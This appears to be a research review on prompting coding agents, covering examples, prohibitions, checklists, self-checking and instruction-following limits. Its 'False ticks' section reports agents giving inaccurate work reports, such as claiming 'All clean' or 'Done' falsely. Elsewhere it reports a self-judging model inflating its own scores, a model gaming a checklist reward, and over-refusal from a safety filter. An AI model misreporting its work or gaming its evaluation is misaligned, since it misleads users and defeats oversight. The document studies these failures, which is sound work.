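Stronger models benefit less from worked examples of reasoning. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) compared prompts with eight examples to prompts with none and found that the examples rarely made strong models more accurate. The examples mainly affected the format of the answer.

Examples can also lower accuracy. *Absurd World* (2026) tests models on puzzles set in altered versions of the real world. DeepSeek-R1-0528, a reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem before answering), solved all the puzzles without examples but 88–98% with examples, depending on the alteration. On one set of puzzles, the older Gemma 2 27B fell to 7%, while Qwen 2.5 72B stayed nearly perfect.

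*TransMode-LLM* (2026) asked models to predict how people will choose to travel. Prompts with one to five examples usually worked best. The comparison favours examples, because it takes the best result from several example counts and compares it with a single prompt that has none. Despite this advantage, some of the strongest reasoning models did best without examples. These three studies tested models on questions, not agents using tools.

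Agents have gained much more. Gupta and colleagues tested a GPT-4o agent on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks such as sending emails and making payments through nine simulated apps. The table shows results on 168 tasks. "Repeated success" is the percentage of tasks the agent solved on multiple runs.

| Demonstrations in the prompt | Tasks solved (%) | Repeated success (%) | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
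| None | 35.1 | 22.0 | 21.9 |
| One handwritten run, the same for every task | 50.6 | 40.5 | 14.6 |
| One of the agent's own runs, chosen at random | 58.9 | 43.5 | 14.8 |
| One of its own runs on a similar task | 64.0 | 57.1 | 13.4 |
| Two of its own runs, chosen to complement each other | 65.8 | 61.3 | 11.5 |

The repeated-success column matters most for reliability. Results with a random run as the example and with a run on a similar task differed by only 5 points in tasks solved but by nearly 14 in repeated success, so the choice of example affected consistency more than average performance. A second run added little to the average, and each extra run used around 100,000 more tokens per task.

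AppWorld counts a task as solved only if the agent made the necessary changes and no others. The examples may therefore have reduced unnecessary changes, but Gupta and colleagues don't report those separately.

*Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) also gave agents their own past successes as examples. The success rate rose from 73% to 89% on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, from 55% to 64% on Wordcraft, and from 75% to 79% on InterCode-SQL, which involves database queries. The method depends on how the system defines success, because an incomplete postcondition would let harmful runs into the collection as good examples.

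The two groups of results are compatible if examples mainly supply information that the model lacks. A strong model can already do the reasoning in a puzzle, but the prompt or the environment has to show it how an unfamiliar app behaves or what this user means by "old". GPT-4o is an older model without reasoning training, so current agents may gain less from examples than these figures suggest.

### Agents copy what they find

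An agent working in a repository sees many examples that nobody intended as examples. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how closely agents follow them. They asked four agents, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, to add a function to a small web program. The tests for each task accepted two solutions, such as returning an identifier as a number or as text.

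When the repository had no similar code, the agents chose the same default in 359 of 360 runs. When all six existing files did the opposite, the agents followed the files, also in 359 of 360 runs. This was partly because the task description told them to follow the existing conventions. But Zhu and colleagues also tested agents in four open-source repositories without giving any guidance about the choice. Among working solutions that a program could classify, the agents matched the nearest code in all 945 solutions to one problem and in 355 of 417 to another.

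Where an example appears could matter more than how many examples there are. When three files handled the same kind of record as the new function, agents copied them in 347 of 360 runs, compared with only 13 when the files handled a related kind. In one setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 copied a single example in 11 of 15 runs when it was in the file that lists tasks, but never copied two examples from the other files. By analogy, an example about deleting old build files may have little effect on how an agent handles a request about branches. If the repository contains a script that deletes every branch beginning with "test", the agent may treat that script as a precedent.

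Zhu and colleagues then tried to override the existing code with a rule, an example or both. The rule specified the wanted choice and gave it precedence over existing code. The example was a line of code showing that choice. The table shows in how many of 15 runs the agent wrote working code with the wanted choice.

| Choice and model | No guidance | Example | Rule | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
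| Identifier, GPT-6 Sol | 0 | 15 | 14 | 15 |
| Response format, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 15 | 15 |
| Response format, GPT-6 Sol | 0 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

The example alone was enough for GPT-6 Sol, but Sonnet usually kept copying the repository's existing code. This doesn't prove that examples are weaker than rules, because only the rule's wording gave it priority over existing code. An example with the words "do this even where existing code differs" might have worked as well as the rule. The rule was also clear enough that an example had nothing to clarify. The experiment is still good evidence that a user who relies on an example should state what it overrides.

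Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Gupta and colleagues gave an agent a contrasting pair or an example marked as bad. The case for contrasting pairs therefore depends on the reasoning that they rule out wrong explanations, and on older results from question answering.

### Anthropic's advice on examples

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, in the edition covering models up to Claude Fable 5, recommends three to five examples. They should resemble the real task, vary enough that the model doesn't pick up unintended patterns, and be wrapped in tags that separate them from the instructions. Anthropic adds that examples also work with its models' extended thinking and can include sample reasoning for the model to imitate.

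Anthropic's older page, *multishot prompting*, also suggested three to five examples but added that more examples meant better performance. The evidence on reasoning models doesn't support that as a general rule. The advice on variety fits the branch case, since the pair of test/login and release-2.4 fails because the agent can pick up an unintended pattern from it. But variety alone wouldn't fix the problem. The agent would learn the same wrong rule from five deletable branches beginning with "test" and five protected ones beginning with "release", even if their authors and dates varied widely.

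### Does naming a forbidden action make it more likely?

Bad examples and prohibitions both put the unwanted action into the prompt, and some prompt writers worry that this makes the action more likely. Rana (2026) tested this idea on forbidden words in *Semantic Gravity Wells*. Rana asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat model, 2,500 questions with an obvious one-word answer, such as the capital of France, but told it not to use that word. Rana sampled 16 answers per question.

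The model broke the prohibition more often when the word was a more natural answer. If P₀ is the probability that the model gives the word when nothing forbids it, the fitted chance of a violation is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76·P₀)),

which is about 5% when P₀ is 0 and 45% when P₀ is 1. In most cases the prohibition did lower the word's probability, just not always by enough. It raised the probability in 27% of the failures and 13% of the successes.

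The increase was most common where the model was already unlikely to use the word. Among about 1,000 questions with P₀ below 0.2, the model's most probable answer contained the forbidden word in 62. In those 62, the prohibition had raised the word's probability by 0.41 on average. Part of that increase is a selection effect, because the average covers only questions where the word appeared. The result still suggests that warning a model against something it was unlikely to do can occasionally make it more likely to do it.

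Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, found a similar rebound after instructions not to mention something. The rebound was stronger when more text, or text on a related subject, followed the instruction. An agent's prompt fills up with related text as it works, so the effect could be worse in agents. But both studies measured words in a model's output, and the effect may not carry over to actions such as deletion, which require an agent to choose and compose a command.

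Evidence from agents gives less reason to worry about prohibitions. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models as coding agents on 60 tasks, three times each, and scored every rule separately. The agents broke rules that forbade something or set a maximum 20.8% of the time, and rules that demanded an action or set a minimum 23.8% of the time. The two groups contained different rules, not the same rules worded in two ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of wording. A language model also helped judge 86.8% of the results.

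Whether a rule conflicts with the model's habits may matter more. All 12 models did worse on rules that went against their usual behaviour, scoring 3.6 to 7.4 points below their overall accuracy. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports a gap of 9.3 points for code written without an agent. It also suggests that "use X" is easier to follow than "do not use Y", but didn't test this separately. People tend to write "do not" about things that models already do too often, so prohibitions can look hard to follow because of the habits they target.

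Zhang and colleagues argue the opposite, that users should tell agents what to avoid rather than what to do. They gave Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, a file of 18 rules and tested it on 35 programming tasks with one rule removed at a time. Removing any one of three prohibitions lowered the success rate by more than 5 percentage points, and removing any one of four positive instructions raised it by more than 5. The other 11 rules made less difference.

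With 35 tasks, a change of 5 points means only two tasks, and the pattern disappears with a threshold of 10 points. Removing "do not refactor unrelated code" had the largest effect, lowering the success rate by 20 points, but even that would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for testing 18 rules. In a related experiment on 58 tasks, randomly chosen rule files from other projects helped as much as carefully selected ones, so the exact wording may have mattered little. The scores also measure whether the agent solved the task, not whether it followed the rule.

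Anthropic's documentation recommends telling the model what to do instead of what not to do, but that advice is about the format of answers, and its sample prompts contain instructions beginning "DO NOT" and "NEVER". In the branch example, "delete only test/login" has a practical advantage over "do not delete test/payments" because it also protects branches the user has forgotten. It doesn't rule out merging or renaming branches, so those actions still need a prohibition.

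A prohibition can also include the alternative. *AgentGuard* (2026), a system that learns rules from coding agents' past mistakes, writes each one with a condition, a forbidden action, any exception, a safe alternative and the stage at which it applies. A rule of this kind for the branches would be:

- When: I ask you to delete old branches without naming them.
- Do not: choose branches by the beginning of their names.
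- Unless: I have told you to use the name.
- Instead: list the candidates with their authors and merge status, and ask me which to delete.
- Apply at: the point before your first delete command.

The "Instead" line gives the agent something useful to do at the moment when it would otherwise have to guess.

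## Checklists inside the prompt

A rule about deleting branches helps only if the agent applies it just before deleting one, which may be a hundred tool calls after it read the rule. An embedded checklist ties the rules to specific points in the work, such as just before the first delete command or the final report.

Four different things go by the name "checklist":

- A prompt author's checklist is for the person writing the prompt. It might contain "Have I named the branch?", and the agent never sees it.
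- An embedded checklist is for the agent, which checks each item before or after it acts ("Does the main line contain all of this branch's commits?").
- A running to-do list records the steps of the task and how far the agent has got ("List the branches: done. Delete test/login: pending").
- A judge's checklist is for a model that scores the result item by item. Ding and colleagues used lists of this kind to score coding agents.

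Few studies have directly tested checklists embedded in agents' prompts, and the case for them is mostly common sense. Researchers have mostly studied to-do lists and the checklists that judges use. They have also measured how well agents check their work unprompted, which gives a baseline that an embedded checklist would have to improve on.

### Cockpits and operating theatres

Pilots use two kinds of checklist. With a read-do list, typical of emergencies, they read each item and carry it out before going on to the next. With a do-confirm list, typical of routine stages such as preparing for take-off, they work from memory and then stop to confirm that they have left nothing out.

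Surgeons borrowed the idea of using checklists. In 2009 Haynes and colleagues reported that after eight hospitals around the world introduced a 19-item surgical checklist, deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients and complications from 11.0% to 7.0%. In 2014 Urbach and colleagues looked for the same effect in 101 hospitals in Ontario, where the government had made hospitals publish how often they used a checklist. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

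The Ontario hospitals reported very high compliance, but in an editorial on the study, the surgeon Lucian Leape argued that the checklist likely failed because staff hadn't really used it. Other explanations are possible, since both studies compared hospitals before and after the change without randomising, and the Ontario patients were at lower risk to begin with. But if Leape is right, the benefit comes from doing the checks, and ticking the boxes adds nothing. An agent can tick a box without doing the check even more easily than a surgical team can, because writing "merged: yes" takes a few tokens whether or not it has looked.

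### What makes an item usable

In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn instructions into checklists, which they then used to train other models. They describe useful items as atomic, necessary and verifiable. An atomic item covers one requirement, a necessary item is one that a correct result must satisfy, and a verifiable item is one that the checker can answer from the material it has. For an agent, that material includes the state of the repository. "Is it safe to delete this branch?" is not verifiable, because no command answers it.

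They also name four common failures. For an instruction to write three bullet points about Paris, for example, "Is the response engaging?" is a spurious criterion, since nobody asked for that. The same failures are easy to commit with the branches:

| Failure | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Under-decomposition | "Is the branch merged and the user's own?" | The agent confirms the merge and ticks the item without checking the author |
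| Over-decomposition | A separate item for each of the branch's 40 commits | The agent works through 40 items that one command could settle |
| Spurious criterion | "Does the name look temporary?" | The name test/payments looks temporary, so the agent counts that in favour of deleting it |
| Missing constraint | No item about the other branches | The agent deletes all three branches and truthfully ticks everything |

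A missing constraint is the hardest failure to notice afterwards, because every tick on the list may be correct.

Splitting a judgement into items helps a model only to a limited extent. Dash and colleagues compared two judge models' verdicts on whole responses with their verdicts on single items. GPT-OSS-20B accepted only 47.7% of correct responses when judging them whole, but 87.3% of satisfied items when judging them separately. Part of that gap arose because a judge of the whole response could also object to content that the official rules ignored. The model improved much less at rejecting bad work, from 66.2% of incorrect responses to 71.7% of unmet items, and the larger GPT-OSS-120B hardly improved at this. Both judges still passed more than a quarter of the requirements that a response had failed to meet. However, they could only read the text, whereas an agent can often settle an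 item by running a command.

### Two checklists for the branches

The first list below is a read-do list for use just before the deletion. It begins, "Before your first delete command, go through these items in order and paste the evidence under each. If an item fails or you can't check it, delete nothing and ask me."

| Item | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The user has named test/login as the branch to delete | The user's own words |
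| There is a record of every branch and its latest commit | The output of `git branch -v` |
| The main line contains every commit on test/login | `git rev-list --count main..test/login` prints 0 |
| The user wrote all the commits that test/login added | The authors of those commits, from the history |
| The command deletes only test/login and forces nothing | The full command, `git branch -d test/login` |

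The command in the third row counts the commits on test/login that the main line lacks. A printed 0 is better evidence than an empty result, because a command that didn't do what the agent intended could also return nothing. If the user has typed only "Delete the old test branches", the agent can't supply the evidence for the first item and has to ask.

The completion checklist is a do-confirm list with this instruction: "Before you report that you have finished, run these checks again, after your last change. Mark each item done, not done or not checked."

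| Item | Evidence |
|---|---|
| test/login is gone | A new `git branch -v` list without it |
| Every other branch points to the same commit as before | The old and new lists, which differ only in the line for test/login |
| Nothing else in the repository has changed | Every command run since the first list that could change anything |
| The report names whatever remains unchecked | A sentence such as "I have not checked the copy on the shared server" |

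The "not checked" mark lets the agent answer honestly when a command fails or it lacks access. If it could only choose between yes and no, it might well choose yes without having checked the item.

### How well agents check their work

In 2024 Cook and colleagues introduced TICK, in which a model turns an instruction into yes-or-no questions and a judge model answers them about a response. The judge's verdicts matched human preferences exactly in 52.2% of cases, compared with 46.4% when it scored responses directly. In a second experiment, a model revised its answers using its own checklist, which raised its score on a set of reasoning tasks by 7.8 percentage points. The models in these experiments only wrote answers to questions, without tools or an environment they could damage.

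The most detailed evidence on agents concerns the checks they choose to run themselves. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, ran ten models three times each on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, which an agent solves by typing commands. In each run, the researchers found the first complete solution, rebuilt the environment as it was at that point and ran the benchmark's official tests. They could then compare the outcome of the agent's first round of checks with the official test results.

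After reaching a complete solution, agents checked it in 99.5% of runs, although the harness's standard prompt didn't tell them to. A checklist item such as "check your work before finishing" would therefore add almost nothing. The bigger problem was the quality of the checks, which exposed only 61.4% of the wrong solutions. The agents then repaired 49.4% of the errors they had exposed. When the checks found nothing wrong, the solution was correct 51.5% of the time.

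That last figure depends on how hard the tasks are. If c is the share of first solutions that are correct, s the share of correct solutions that pass the agent's checks, and d the share of wrong solutions that the checks expose, then

P(correct | pass) = s·c / (s·c + (1 − d)(1 − c)).

In these tests c was about 0.32, s 0.90 and d 0.61, so a pass was about 52% reliable. If 90% of first solutions had been correct, checks of the same quality would have made a pass about 95% reliable. Removing one branch is probably closer to the 90% case, at least once the agent knows which branch the user means.

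Better models were not better at finding their own mistakes. Checks by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 exposed 49.6% and 57.8% of their wrong solutions, compared with 69.8% for the much weaker Qwen3.5-9B. Perhaps a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. Language models labelled the checks and their results, and were 77–87% accurate on a sample of 20 runs that people had reviewed, so small differences between models may not be reliable.

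An agent can run a genuine check that is still too narrow, such as confirming only that the test/login branch is gone. The best argument for an embedded checklist is that its author can add checks the agent wouldn't have thought of, such as comparing the other branches before and after the deletion.

*Done Is Not Correct* (2026) tested whether agents that build objects in computer-aided design software claim success more accurately when they measure the object first. Agents that worked in a single step claimed to have finished in 153 of 156 attempts, but only 64.1% of those claims were correct. Agents that measured first claimed to have finished in 80.8% of attempts, and 96.0% of those claims were correct. They also succeeded more often, in 77.6% of attempts against 64.1%. The measuring agents worked in a loop with tools, which may have helped them in other ways, and the test included only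 13 tasks. Still, the drop in wrong claims was large, from about 55 to 5.

Results are less encouraging when the agent grades itself. *Vestrum* (2026), a system that searches for better harness designs, comes closest to testing an embedded completion checklist. One of its designs for Terminal-Bench had the agent grade its finished work against each requirement in turn. The agent did better on two tasks but worse on others, and the design was discarded during the search.

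The search did keep a gate, a small program in the harness that blocked each edit until an invariant and a way to test it existed. The search adopted the gate together with three other changes, so the gate's own contribution is unknown. Another design, in which a program made the agent fill in a ledger before its first write, did no better than the ordinary Claude Code harness. Forcing an agent to complete a list evidently isn't enough if the items don't help with the task.

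Programs can also check some pre-action items. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested a program that examines shell commands before they run. It caught 95.8% of invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of valid ones. Such a check would protect the user from a mistyped option, but not from a valid command that deletes release-2.4.

### To-do lists

Many harnesses give the model a to-do list tool. The list helps an agent keep its place in a long task, but finishing a listed step doesn't show that the result is right.

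*CP-Agent* (2025) describes an agent for constraint problems, in which a solution has to satisfy a set of rules. The experiment ran the agent with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 20 easy and 20 hard problems, three times each with the to-do tool and three times without. On the easy problems, the tool raised average token use from 15,000 to 44,000 and average time from 18 to 38 seconds. On the hard ones, it helped with three problems that the agent had previously failed.

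Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, switched a similar list on and off in an otherwise unchanged harness. The harness asked for a plan before the first action and added the current plan to the model's input on every later turn. The weaker of their four models solved more tasks with the list because they kept going long enough to attempt an edit. The stronger ones solved about as many as before at a lower cost, mainly because they did less redundant checking after their edits. A to-do list is therefore a poor way to get a capable model to check more, unless the user lists the checks as steps.

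### Checklists for training and scoring

Judges' checklists have produced clearer gains, but for a different purpose, training models. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer responses that scored higher on a checklist written for each instruction. The model improved on all five benchmarks. In early attempts, it sometimes gave an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself, apparently because that was enough to earn a good score. The researchers then added a requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly.

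Dash and colleagues trained a small model with a separate model as judge, which raised its score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, from 73.9% to as much as 85.0%. When the model judged its own responses without safeguards, its IFEval score fell to 55.1% after 400 training steps, while the scores it gave itself rose. A model in ordinary use can't drift this way because its weights don't change, but the result is a warning against letting an agent be the only judge of its own work.

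Checklists don't always make a judge more accurate either. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama et al., 2025) tested six ways of generating checklists with eight judge models, using the checklists only where a judge's repeated verdicts disagreed. This made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations when the judge chose the better of two responses, and in none when it scored a single response.

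### False ticks

A false tick is an item that the agent reports as done when it isn't. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) measured a slightly broader category in real sessions between developers and coding agents: claims that the agent's own records contradicted or didn't support. Of 435 work reports, 162 (37.2%) contained at least one such claim, and 57 contained three or more. The sessions came from developers of public projects who had agreed to share their logs, so the rate could differ in company work.

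Yang and colleagues also sorted 339 unfaithful claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted. In 69.3% of them, the agent overstated what its work had achieved. It misstated whether or when it had done something, or what that action had changed, in only 3.8%. In most cases the agent had done real work but concluded too much from it. Invented checks may be more common than these cases suggest, because users notice a broken feature more easily than a test that never ran.

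In one session, an agent ran a tool that looks for faults in code, kept only the line "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." and reported "All clean". That line can also appear when the tool has found errors, and a later run did find one. In another session, an agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes and reported "Done", but it had pushed them to the wrong copy of the project. An agent could make the same mistake with the branches if it deleted test/login on the user's computer, pasted a list that correctly lacks it, and reported the branch gone while it remained on the shared server. If the user meant the server, the tick would be false even though the list was real.

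Asking for a careful check of every item doesn't prevent this. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 sessions, describes a developer who asked an agent to recheck a task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent reported that 10 of 10 items were in place and the feature was complete. The developer then tried to add an IP address and got an error because the database lacked a necessary column.

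Evidence can also be out of date. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, found nine final reports that the record didn't support. In four of them, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, described the output of a file that differed from every version it had run. The completion checklist for the branches therefore requires new checks after the last change.

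In all nine of those reports, the agent claimed that the work was complete. None of the 21 reports in which an agent admitted to partial completion or failure conflicted with the record. The numbers are small, but they suggest that users can generally believe an agent that says it hasn't finished, and should spend their time checking the items that agents mark as done.

A second model can help with that. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and the records of the work and asked it to find any unfaithful claims. It found 59.7% of them, and 78.8% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. A version that checked each claim against the known types of error found 87.0%, and 90.9% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The two versions also differed in other ways, and people had to decide what counted as unfaithful, so the gain may not come entirely from the list of error types. It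 is still consistent with the view that specific items work better than a general request to look for problems.

Yang and colleagues recommend that a report state exactly what each claim is about, under what conditions it was checked, what record supports it and what is still unverified. For the branches, the agent could write, "I deleted test/login from this computer's copy. The lists from before and after show no other change. I have not checked the shared server."

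## How much written instruction a model can follow

The branch contract contains about 15 obligations, its two checklists add nine items, and a few rules from the project's context file bring the total to 30 clauses. If an agent keeps each clause with probability p, independently of the others, it keeps all n with probability pⁿ, which is the formula for pass^k with clauses in place of attempts. With 30 clauses, the agent would keep them all 55% of the time if p is 0.98 and 74% of the time if p is 0.99. To keep all 30 nine times out of ten, it would have to keep each one about 99.65% of the time.

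Independence is only an approximation, because one misunderstanding can break several clauses at once. An agent that mistakes test/payments for the target branch breaks the target clause, the prohibition on touching other branches and the postcondition together. When breaches cluster, more runs are free of them than the formula predicts, as in the coding tasks of Ding and colleagues. If an agent keeps each of 30 clauses 98% of the time, the share of runs without a breach can be anywhere from 40%, when every breach falls in a different run (30 × 2% = 60% of runs contain one), to 98%, when all the breaches fall in the same runs.

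### Predicting joint compliance

The calculation also assumes that p stays the same as the list grows. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, tested this by adding one to ten rules to the same writing tasks and one to six style rules to the same programming problems. The rules covered things like required keywords, length and capital letters. None of them conflicted, and a program checked whether each was followed.

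For ten rules, the researchers estimated how often a model would follow all of them by multiplying the rates at which it followed each rule on its own. This estimate was off by 34 percentage points on average. When they multiplied rates measured with the other nine rules present, the estimate was off by only 2 points. The simple calculation was therefore wrong mainly in its value of p, because each rule became harder to follow when others were present. In the most extreme case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed a limit on line length 97% of the time when that was the only style rule, and 2% of the time when there were five others.

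The number of rules alone predicted fairly well how often a model would follow all of them. A formula fitted to prompts with up to nine rules predicted the rate for ten rules to within 3 points on average, but one fitted to prompts with up to five rules was off by 15 points. A user can therefore test a short contract and extrapolate to a slightly longer one, but not to one twice as long.

The measured pass rate also depends on how responses are checked. On the ten-rule prompts, 21.3% of responses passed every rule when a program checked them, and 65.7% did when GPT-4o judged them. These experiments used models from 2024 and early 2025, and Harada and colleagues left out conditional rules ("if the check fails, stop"), which are common in contract-style prompts.

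### Hundreds of keyword rules

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) published the first large result on longer lists in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* They tested 20 models on IFScale, a benchmark in which a model must write a business report that includes between 10 and 500 specified words. When the list had 500 words, the best model included only 68% of them.

*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews earlier work in which the decline differed by model. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost perfect up to a critical number of words and then deteriorated quickly. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined steadily, and GPT-4o lost most of its accuracy early. With 150–200 words in the list, models omitted later words noticeably more often than early ones. That is a reason to put the most important prohibitions first, although a few models in other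 experiments were more likely to follow items at the end of the list.

These figures are out of date. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026) describes a repeat of the test in May 2026 by a company that sells software for monitoring agents. The newer models were at or near 100% with 500 words, so Arize lengthened the list:

- GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip.
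- Gemini 3.1 Pro did very well up to 5,000. Beyond that, it sometimes used its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report.
- Claude Opus 4.7 included about half the words at 5,000. It also refused many requests, apparently because certain combinations of words set off a safety filter.
- DeepSeek V4 Pro began to omit words at about 750 and left out nearly half at 2,000.

Nobody has peer reviewed these results, and Arize acknowledges that including words is only a proxy for following instructions in general.

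Eliav's experiment with essay rules, also from 2026, seems to contradict them, since its five models almost never followed all of 80 rules. Part of the difference comes from counting only the attempts that follow every rule. A model that has a 95% chance of following each of 80 rules, independently of the others, follows all of them in only 1.7% of attempts. A long report also has more room for required words than Eliav's short essays did.

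### Instruction capacity

In an October 2026 paper, Kutomanov, an independent researcher, measured how many rules a model can follow. The prompt lists rules of the form "replace this word with that one", followed by a text of random words that the model must copy while making every replacement. The rules are equally simple, none affects another, and a program can compute the right answer. Kutomanov defined instruction capacity as the number of rules a model can handle while still making 95% of the replacements correctly. For GPT-4o mini this was 37–38 rules, or 18–19 when every word in the text had to be replaced.

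A month later, Kutomanov (2026) revised the method in *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load*. In most of the failures counted earlier, the model had lost its place in the text, for example by skipping a passage or copying one twice. At most 16% of the failures were wrong replacements in the right place. The new paper separately counts lost places, wrong replacements and changes to words that no rule covers.

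It also defines capacity as the number of rules at which correct replacement falls to 50%. Texts vary in difficulty, and the amount of variation changes with the load. This moves the point at which the average reaches 95%, but not the point at which it reaches 50%, because the easier and harder texts balance out there. The table gives the capacities with 95% confidence intervals. The last column shows how long an answer can get before correct replacement falls to 50%.

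| Model | Capacity in rules | Answer length in words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36.4 (32.8–40.4) | 18,382* |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 34.3 (29.8–39.4) | 842 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 23.5 (20.9–26.4) | 169,628* |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 18.8 (15.3–23.2) | 4,524 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 17.0 (15.8–18.1) | 39,459 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 14.6 (13.4–15.9) | 932 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 10.0 (8.0–12.6) | 197 |

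(An asterisk marks an extrapolation beyond the lengths tested.)

At capacity a model gets half its replacements wrong, so these numbers are not safe limits for a contract. The table includes none of the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. GPT-4o mini has the highest capacity although it is an old, small model, and the ranking by answer length is quite different. The measure probably reflects a particular kind of copying more than the ability to follow instructions in general.

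Keyword and replacement rules are also much easier to count than real obligations. A report satisfies "include the word revenue" if the word appears once. "If a check fails, delete nothing" applies only when a check fails, which the agent has to recognise, perhaps after fifty commands, and "do not delete, rename, merge or move any other branch" puts four prohibitions in one sentence. AgentIF, a 2025 benchmark built from the instructions of real agent applications, is closer to testing obligations like these. Kutomanov reports that the best model tested on it fully followed fewer than 30% of the instructions. A model that can include 2,000 keywords in a report may therefore still break a contract of eight clauses.

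### Context files

Context files are the largest natural test of standing instructions, since more than 60,000 open-source repositories contain one. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they help coding agents solve tasks. It used 300 tasks from popular Python repositories that had no context files, and a new set of 138 tasks from 12 less well-known repositories whose developers had written one. The developers' files averaged 641 words.

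Four agents attempted each task once with no context file and once with a model-generated one. On the second set, they also attempted each task with the developers' own file. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder. The p-value in the table is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the files had no effect.

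| Context file, compared with none | Tasks | Change in success rate (%) | p-value | Change in cost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-generated, popular repositories | 300 | −0.5 | 0.87 | +20 |
| Model-generated, less-known repositories | 138 | −2 | 0.37 | +23 |
| Developer-written, less-known repositories | 138 | +2.4 | 0.21 | +19 |

None of the changes in success was statistically significant, though the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones (p = 0.038). The extra cost varied widely. The developers' files raised the cost per task from $0.38 to $0.54 for GPT-5.2 and from $0.18 to $0.19 for GPT-5.1 mini.

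The agents largely followed the files. They used uv, a tool for installing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They also ran more tests and searched and read more files, and GPT-5.2 used 20% more reasoning tokens with the developers' files. Descriptions of how the repository was organised didn't help agents reach the relevant code sooner. GPT-5.1 mini searched for the context file and read it, sometimes repeatedly, although the harness had already put it in the prompt.

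Gloaguen and colleagues point out that they tested only Python, which models know well from training, and did not measure the code's security or efficiency. They recommend leaving out generated files and limiting handwritten ones to instructions that the repository doesn't already contain.

In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) varied how the agent received its instructions. The tasks came from three Python repositories. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 of them, and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted 17. Each task ran three times without a context file, three times with the whole file in the prompt, and three times with reference pages the agent could open when needed. Hidden tests decided whether an attempt passed.

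| Agent | No file (% passed) | File in the prompt (% passed) | Pages on demand (% passed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53.3 | 55.6 | 55.6 |
| Codex | 58.8 | 56.9 | 52.9 |

Khatri uses these results to rule out differences above 10 points for Claude Code and above 15 for Codex. These bounds are tentative because, by Khatri's simulation, an experiment of this size would detect a true difference of 30 points only 57% of the time, and detecting 10 points reliably would take 120 to 200 tasks. The comparison with the on-demand pages was also flawed, because in two repositories those pages contained roughly 10 and 18 times as much text as the context file.

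### Why obedience can rise while success does not

A context file raises the success rate only if it prevents a mistake that would have made the agent fail. Khatri examined attempts that narrowly failed and found mistakes of skill. In one task, the code had to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a login failed. A file of project conventions wouldn't have prevented that. Claude Code failed 47% of its attempts without a file. If a file could have prevented one in ten of those failures, following it perfectly would have raised the success rate by less than 5 percentage points, far too little for Khatri's experiment to detect.

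The tests also don't check whether agents follow most of the instructions in context files. For example, an agent can pass without using the required tool to install packages. Gloaguen and colleagues also had a model rewrite the descriptions of their 138 tasks to make them precise, so the files had less missing information to supply than they would in ordinary work.

Following rules can get in the way of the task. In an experiment by Mittal, which Kutomanov describes, one model's accuracy on school arithmetic problems fell from 93% to 27% when it also had to follow rules about the form of its answer. Following instructions also does harm when the instructions are wrong. According to *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), Xu and Wu found that Claude Code and Codex followed an out-of-date instruction file in about 90% of choices unless the researchers added a one-sentence correction.

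Instructions can still improve the way an agent works. The context file for opshin, one of Khatri's repositories, warns that the full test suite takes over 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.67 times per attempt without the file, 2.44 times with the file in the prompt and 1.67 times with the pages on demand. Average time fell from 2,689 seconds to just over 2,000. Khatri noticed this only after the experiment, and it is based on five tasks, so it needs confirmation.

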